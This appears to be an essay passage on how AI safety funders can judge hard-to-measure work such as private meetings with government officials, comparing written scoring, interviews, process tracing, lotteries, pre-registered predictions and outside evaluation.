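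The skills of AI research should be easier to write down than those of building lasers. Published code includes many of the settings that a paper leaves out, and anyone can copy it exactly. A good online course can cover the standard mistakes. If most of what a newcomer lacks is knowledge that could be written down but hasn't been, a senior researcher who spent a few months writing such a course could help thousands of people, but might help only five or ten by mentoring for the same time. A course is also more legible than mentoring, so a bias toward legible outputs may favor the better option here. However, published code contains the experiment that worked and usually leaves out the ten that the researcher considered and rejected, which are the best examples of research taste.

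AI systems do a growing share of research, which could make taste either more or less scarce. Suppose there are 100 possible experiments, five of which would teach researchers something important, and a team has time for ten. If the team chooses at random, it will find an average of 0.5 of the important results. If good taste doubles its success rate, it will find an average of one. If AI systems can run all 100 experiments, the team will find all five with or without good taste, and taste in choosing experiments will matter little. Someone will still have to notice which five results matter and decide whether the problem was worth 100 experiments.

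Ma and colleagues expected that kind of judgement to remain scarce. They wrote in 2020 that scientific facts are increasingly "just a click away" while human creativity remains limited. Collins's example of the baker suggests something similar, since the machine takes over the work but people still decide what is good enough.

There is some reason to doubt both predictions. In 2001 Collins wrote that people can acquire some abilities only through apprenticeship and unconscious imitation, and gave the example of speaking one's native language acceptably. Language models have since learned to produce fluent sentences from enormous numbers of examples, although nobody could write down all the rules. A machine may therefore be able to learn a skill that people can't put into instructions, if there are enough examples.

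Many of the best examples of research taste are in conversations that nobody recorded. If mentors and students kept notes of which ideas they rejected and why, both newcomers and AI systems might learn from them. This would help if the mentors have good taste, but it would also make each mentor easier to replace and spread any mistakes in their judgement much further than teaching one apprentice at a time does.

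## Ways to judge work that leaves few papers

Suppose a small nonprofit asks for $500,000 over two years to bring AI researchers and government officials together. It plans a private half-day meeting each month, with no published minutes. The organisers hope that officials will learn to interpret safety tests of new models and know whom to call in an emergency. After two years, the project will have produced 24 attendance lists and perhaps no papers.

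Future Matters, a think tank in Berlin, found that 13 of 22 major donors who earn money to give it away didn't know whether AI governance work achieves anything (Lewars 2026, *AI governance work needs much better monitoring*). The 13 included four of the six donors who worked at leading AI companies. The sample is small, but it is direct evidence for the first premise of the charge. Lewars blames donors for not asking the right questions, though he runs an advisory firm that helps donors ask them.

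Asking better questions costs money. Jason Green-Lowe, whose advocacy group closed after AI safety funders refused to support it, estimates that a professional analyst could write criteria and manage one grant round in three months for about $50,000. That is about $800 per working day, a rate that can also be used to estimate the cost of the other methods.

### Written scores or personal judgment

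Green-Lowe wants funders to score applications against written criteria. He did this for five years at HomeBase, which ran yearly competitions for homelessness grants in about 30 American counties. A rehousing programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised, three for enrolling clients in health insurance and two for helping them raise their incomes. When a result was hard to count, HomeBase described in detail what it wanted, and independent judges scored each part. HomeBase then published the total scores.

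He would let grantmakers overrule a score if they explained in writing why it was misleading. He thinks scoring forces funders to decide what matters to them and lets outsiders object. For example, he criticises one foundation for awarding five times as many points for disabled people in an applicant's leadership as for showing that the project is needed. He could make that criticism only because the foundation had published its weights.

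One grantmaker told Green-Lowe that applicants would game explicit targets. If a funder scored advocacy groups by their meetings in Congress, the groups might schedule hundreds of pointless ones with staff who have no say. Green-Lowe replied that the funder could also score the quality of the meetings, and keep adding items until the total reasonably approximated the goal. Restaurants know what food inspectors check, but cleaning is still the easiest way for them to look clean. At homeless shelters, he counted the people in beds and also checked that the beds were clean and big enough. He accepts that a one-page checklist would be too weak for a billion-dollar grant, but doubts that many groups would try to game a five-page checklist for a million-dollar one.

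Adding a measure to a scorecard may not be enough to correct the ranking. Suppose a funder gives one point per meeting, up to 60. Group A holds 60 short briefings for interns, and group B holds 24 long sessions with officials who write rules. The funder then adds ten points for each official who later comes back with a question, up to 30. B earns all 30 and A earns none, but A still scores higher, 60 to 54. The funder can fix this by changing the weights, but only if it already knows that B's meetings are better.

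Green-Lowe's examples avoid this problem because the items on the list contribute directly to the goal. A clean kitchen makes food safer, and a homeless person needs a bed. But nobody knows how many meetings with officials it takes to make a catastrophe less likely. To score the quality of a meeting, the funder also needs somebody who can recognise a good one, so it still relies on the personal judgment that Green-Lowe wanted to restrain.

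His position contains a tension, because he wants more legible criteria in order to help less legible work. The measures he suggests for policy groups include favourable press mentions, endorsements in congressional press releases and edits to bills. The invented grant could do a lot of good and score zero on all of these. If former researchers wrote one rubric for every kind of applicant, they might well award points for publications.

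A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, who compared himself to a start-up investor, defended the opposite approach of relying on his own view of what mattered in the world and whether a plan would work. He admitted that this made his decisions harder for applicants to predict, but expected it to lead to less gaming and less chasing of prestige.

Green-Lowe is right about competitions between similar projects whose results are easy to check. If 30 groups want to run the same ten-week course, a funder should probably score them. The manager is right about an unusual series of private meetings, provided the person judging it knows the field. Honig's findings on aid in unpredictable countries support the same conclusion.

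In both cases the funder can still write down its criteria and its reasons. Green-Lowe complains that Open Philanthropy's letter refusing his group addressed at most three of the funder's six published criteria. He never saw the internal write-up, which may have covered the rest. For the invented grant, writing a paragraph on each criterion would take perhaps half a day, or $400. A colleague could then notice that the investigator hadn't asked whether officials trusted the organisers. This check fails if the investigator has already decided and picks reasons to fit.

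Another manager at the fund once suggested comparing all projects by "micro-dooms" averted per dollar, where one micro-doom is a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. He later decided that such estimates were too hard to get right. Green-Lowe thinks that grantmakers who can't estimate even the order of magnitude don't know enough to choose between individual grants. That goes too far, because a grantmaker may be able to tell that officials are more likely to listen to one organiser than another without knowing whether the meetings would avert one micro-doom or a thousand.

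### Asking the officials

An evaluator could interview twelve officials who attended and four who stopped coming. At half a day per interview, including notes, the interviews would take eight days and cost about $6,400, or 1.3% of the grant. Lewars has found it surprisingly effective to call congressional staff and ask how influential an advocacy project was.

The evaluator could first ask officials whose advice they used on a particular rule, and see whether anyone mentions the organisers unprompted. She shouldn't begin by asking whether the meetings were useful, because officials may be polite about a free event or loyal to a friend. She would have to keep the answers confidential, so other funders would have to trust her summary.

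Even an honest answer can mislead an evaluator. Lewars recalls an organisation telling him that someone it had placed in government had written the memo on an AI safety decision for the National Security Council. About a week before that conversation, the administration had ignored the memo and done the exact opposite of what it recommended. An evaluator who interviewed only the memo's writer could have counted this as a success.

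### Checking each step of a claim

Process tracing, a method from political science, checks each step of a causal claim against other explanations. Suppose the organisers say that a researcher's talk in March led an agency to add a testing clause to its draft rule in June. The evaluator might compare dated drafts, read emails and find out whether a company had already proposed the clause.

*Straws-in-the-wind, Hoops and Smoking Guns* (Punton and Welle, 2015) explains what the method offers evaluators of aid projects. A "straw in the wind" is a weak hint. A "hoop" is a test that a true claim has to pass, such as whether the clause was written after the talk. A "smoking gun" is evidence that would be very unlikely if the claim were false, such as an email in which the official asks the researcher for the exact wording.

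Some evaluators combine process tracing with Bayes' rule. In this invented calculation, the evaluator starts with a 30% probability that the talk led to the clause.

| What the evaluator finds | Chance of finding it if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clause was written after the talk | 99% | 60% | 41% |
| She then finds the email | 30% | 1% | 95% |
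| Or she searches and finds no email | 70% | 99% | 33% |

The email would be nearly conclusive, but its absence would barely count against the organisers, since officials often ask for wording by phone. The evaluator has to guess all the percentages in the middle columns, but writing them down at least lets a critic change one and see how much difference it makes.

Oxfam, which campaigns on poverty, tried process tracing on its own policy work. Its *Effectiveness Review* describes a January 2013 evaluation of a campaign for free universal health care in Ghana. Oxfam's draft protocol, *Process Tracing*, ends with giving a campaign a "contribution score" for each outcome. The score makes hidden work legible to donors, though a busy donor may skip the report that explains it.

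Befani (2016) argues that conventional estimates of net effect can't capture everything that shapes a policy, and that evaluators should ask whether a clearly defined process of change took place. This is a sensible aim for the invented grant, but funders also need to know the net effect, and IIED's *Process tracing with Bayesian updating* notes that the method can't estimate it. The evaluator might become almost certain that the talk produced the clause without learning whether the clause makes anyone safer, or whether another adviser would have suggested it in July.

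A careful trace might take 30 days and cost $24,000, nearly 5% of the grant, so the evaluator could afford only one or two. Organisers will also tend to put forward their best story, so she should choose some meetings at random and look for any effects of those, as well as checking the success the organisers picked.

### Comparing people who came with people who didn't

Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, audited 17 of the field's talent programmes in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026). None had published results for a comparison group. Only two gave the response rate for the surveys behind their claims, and none had set its measures of success before a cohort began. She estimated that such programmes had received at least $70 million.

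Thomas-Walters proposed comparing people who barely got into a programme with people who barely missed. Programmes already have application scores, and an evaluator can find many of the applicants' later jobs and papers online. A team member at ML4Good, which runs training camps, objected that it ran a camp mostly for the three best participants, who often had more impact than the other twelve combined, and that a comparison near the cutoff would never include them. Thomas-Walters replied to another commenter with a similar worry that the most impressive applicants were also the most likely to have succeeded without the programme. Neither side had data on this, but her design would still help a funder decide whether to pay for more places.

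If 40 officials wanted to attend the meetings and there was room for 20, the organisers could choose them by lottery, then ask all 40 a year later whom they would call in an AI emergency. This might take 15 days of work and cost $12,000. If 20% of the officials who lost the draw named an independent researcher, the survey could reliably detect a difference only if about 60% of those who won did. A survey of 400 officials across ten similar grants could detect a rise from 20% to about 32%.

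A lottery is also politically awkward, because the organisers won't want to turn away the one official who is drafting the rule. They might invite a few people outright and draw lots for the other places. Officials who attend may also pass on what they learn to colleagues who lost the draw, which would make the meetings look less useful than they were.

Despite these problems, programmes with hundreds of applicants have little excuse for never trying a comparison. MATS, the largest fellowship in the audit, objected to randomising admissions because mentors volunteer their time and want the best fellows. But Thomas-Walters's main proposal only requires reviewing past decisions. ML4Good responded to the audit by publishing its impact assessment and said it would aim to add a comparison group for its next cohort.

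### Predictions made before the grant

Lewars recommends that funder and grantee agree on a few indicators before the funder pays any money. The grantee estimates its chance of achieving each one, then reports once a year, including on failures. A climate advocacy group that worked with his firm gave itself a 60% chance of protecting tax credits for advanced geothermal and nuclear power, and a 25% chance of protecting an energy department loan programme. Lewars would count a target such as 50 meetings with lawmakers as an activity, not a result.

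The organisers of the invented grant might predict a 60% chance that five officials will contact a researcher unprompted within a year, and a 20% chance that an agency document will use a definition from one of the meetings within two years. Giving such numbers makes it harder to raise money with grand promises. A funder will also suspect a group of choosing only easy targets if all its predictions are at 95%.

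Lewars thinks a plan takes a grantee about half a day. Someone who had done this work inside an organisation replied that it usually takes longer even for one funder, and much longer when several funders each negotiate their own indicators. Two days of staff time would cost about $1,600, which is still cheap for a $500,000 grant. Funders could reduce the burden by sharing one set of indicators.

A few predictions are weak evidence of anyone's judgment. If a grantmaker gives 20 outcomes a 25% chance each, she should expect five to happen, but anything from two to eight would be unsurprising. A prediction can also come true even if the grant had no effect, because the agency might have used the definition anyway. Comparing forecasts with and without the donation doesn't easily solve this. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, a post by an employee of a forecasting company, points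 out that a donor's gift is itself evidence that a project is good, since the donor wouldn't otherwise have funded it. A forecaster who reasons this way will overestimate the money's effect.

Open Philanthropy and Longview already make predictions about grants they approve or recommend. They could learn more by also predicting what will happen to some applicants they reject. If rejected policy groups regularly did better than predicted and rejected research groups didn't, that would suggest a bias.

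### Outside evaluators and reserved money

An outside evaluator could do all the interviews, trace one claim and run the lottery survey in about 53 days for about $42,000, or 8% of the grant. Doing this for every grant would waste a lot of money, but doing it for one grant in five, chosen at random, would cost less than 2% of the total granted.

Funders and grantees disagree about who should do this kind of evaluation. In the comments on *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, MATS said that Coefficient Giving had studied its impact in detail several times but never published the results. MATS thought Coefficient might do this better than an independent evaluator who knew less about AI safety. Lewars replied that grantmakers are good at comparing opportunities, which is a different skill from measuring impact. MATS then agreed that a capable independent team would be better but thought it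 would be hard to hire. An outside evaluator who interviewed Coefficient's staff could use some of their knowledge and would have less reason than they do to conclude that their grants were good. But in a small field, the evaluator may hope for more work from the same funder.

Hits-based funders may fear that critics will seize on their failures. *Review of past grants*, an outsider's call to re-examine the Long-Term Future Fund's grants, singled out $100,000 for a video game. Someone replied that most early-stage projects fail and begged donors not to expect GiveWell's level of rigour. One failed game is poor evidence against a fund that expects most of its grants to fail, but a review of 50 randomly chosen grants could show whether the successes made up for the failures. According to Lewars, GiveWell itself began reviewing its past grants systematically only in 2025, and found that some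 had done better than its models predicted and some worse.

A funder can avoid comparing meetings with papers by reserving part of its budget for policy work. It then judges the invented grant only against similar projects. This needs no new evidence and takes almost no effort to set up, but the funder may support weak projects to use up the money.

The two thousand proposals illustrate the loss. If the fair evaluator reserved money for the 40 workshops with the highest readings, they would be worth 14.3 each on average, slightly below the bar of 15. A reserve helps more if she uses it to hire people who know workshops well. If their evidence were as good as the four independent references in the earlier example, the best 40 would be worth 16.5 each. A reserve could also correct an evaluator who wrongly assumes that workshops have a mean value of 8. She would expect her 40 to average 12.8,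 and if she could measure their results, she would learn that she had been too pessimistic.

### What science has tried

Journal editors and publishers drafted the Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA) at a meeting in San Francisco in December 2012. It recommends that funders and employers not judge papers or scientists by journal impact factor, and that they also consider datasets, software and influence on policy. Thousands of organisations and individuals have signed, but signing takes little effort, and a committee can endorse the declaration and still give an article extra weight because it appeared in *Nature*.

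Some funders, including UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, now use a narrative CV, in which applicants describe their contributions in prose instead of listing publications. It covers helping other people develop and contributing to the wider research community, so one of Oettl's helpful immunologists could have mentioned the advice she gave. An organiser of the invented meetings could describe how she persuaded a sceptical official to attend, and name someone who can confirm it. This might take her a day to write. However, the format favours good writers, and language models now make a persuasive story very easy to produce. The limited evidence mostly concerns applicants' and reviewers' opinions of the format, and doesn't establish that funders chose better people.

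The Research Excellence Framework is a national exercise that guides how much public research money British universities get. Universities may submit software, data and exhibitions to it, but they mostly submit papers and books. The Hidden REF campaign asks them to make at least 5% of their submissions something other than traditional publications, and it has run a competition to celebrate neglected outputs and people such as technicians. The next exercise is planned for 2029, so it is too early to see whether the target worked. The universities' choices so far suggest that even when a funder says it welcomes other kinds of work, applicants also have to believe that the judges will reward it.

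The narrative CV is somewhat encouraging for AI safety funders and is easy to copy, but none of these reforms has been shown to lead to better funding decisions.

### Who would do the judging

All of this takes time that grantmakers don't have. Coefficient Giving's hiring appeal, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, predicted that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. At $500,000 each, that is 60 grants. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, guessed that he had spent a third of his time at Coefficient on things other than grantmaking. With the same split, someone working 230 days a year would have about two and a half days per grant, which is not enough for the interviews alone. Hazell regularly saw seemingly fundable proposals rejected or delayed too long because nobody had time to evaluate them properly.

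With active grantmaking, a funder could recruit an organiser for the invented meetings before anyone had a record to show, but this takes even more staff time per dollar. It can also go wrong when, as Kim (2026) describes in *What's wrong with grantmaking?*, a grantmaker persuades somebody to put effort into an application, realises while evaluating it that the applicant isn't a good fit, and has to say no.

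Kim proposes separating the design of a project from the choice of who will run it. An applicant now has to work out what the field needs, plan a project and prove that she can carry it out. If the plan were already published, a funder could assess only whether the applicant can carry it out. The Institute for Progress pays $10,000 for each project proposal it publishes, even if the author doesn't want to lead the project. Atlas Computing, a nonprofit, is trying to employ people full-time to find and plan neglected projects.

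That would probably work well for a new safety test or a piece of software. It would work less well for the invented grant, because officials come to private meetings largely because of who invites them. If a stranger tried the same plan, nobody might come, so the funder still has to judge the applicant's relationships.

One commenter on Coefficient's appeal questioned whether more grantmakers are needed. He pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires temporary evaluators, himself included, who investigate for a month or two and then move millions of dollars. He argued that Coefficient could do the same if this works, and that the fund should stop if it doesn't. A member of Coefficient's staff replied that the fund mostly responds to applications, whereas most of Coefficient's new staff time would probably go into strategy and creating projects. That distinction is fair, but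 it doesn't explain why Coefficient couldn't use temporary evaluators for ordinary applications and free its permanent staff for the rest.

Hiring is slow partly because few qualified people want to make grants full-time, according to a commenter who took a funder's perspective. Part-timers need as much vetting and do less work. The fellowship programme in MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* trains junior grantmakers by letting them help lead real investigations. But it is for technical grants, and people trained there may be no better at judging a meeting with officials. Green-Lowe would rather recruit political advocates and staff from traditional foundations, which would help more with this grant.

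*We Don't Need Better Grant Officers; We Need Better Gates* rejects hiring more people to exercise discretion, on the grounds that applicants will exploit any system based on reputation. Brooks (2026), in *We're building grantmaking.ai*, proposes a public database of AI safety projects that need money, with information to help funders decide whom to trust. Sharing references could save funders from all making the same phone calls. But the organisers of private meetings can't post their best evidence in public, so a database might make legible projects even easier to fund without helping theirs.

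A grantmaker with two and a half days could spend half a day writing down her reasons, half a day agreeing on predictions, and a day and a half interviewing three officials. An outside evaluator could do the longer studies on the one grant in five chosen by lottery. If she has never worked in politics, at least one of the three people she interviews should be a former official with no connection to the organisers, and she should ask that person what a good meeting would look like.
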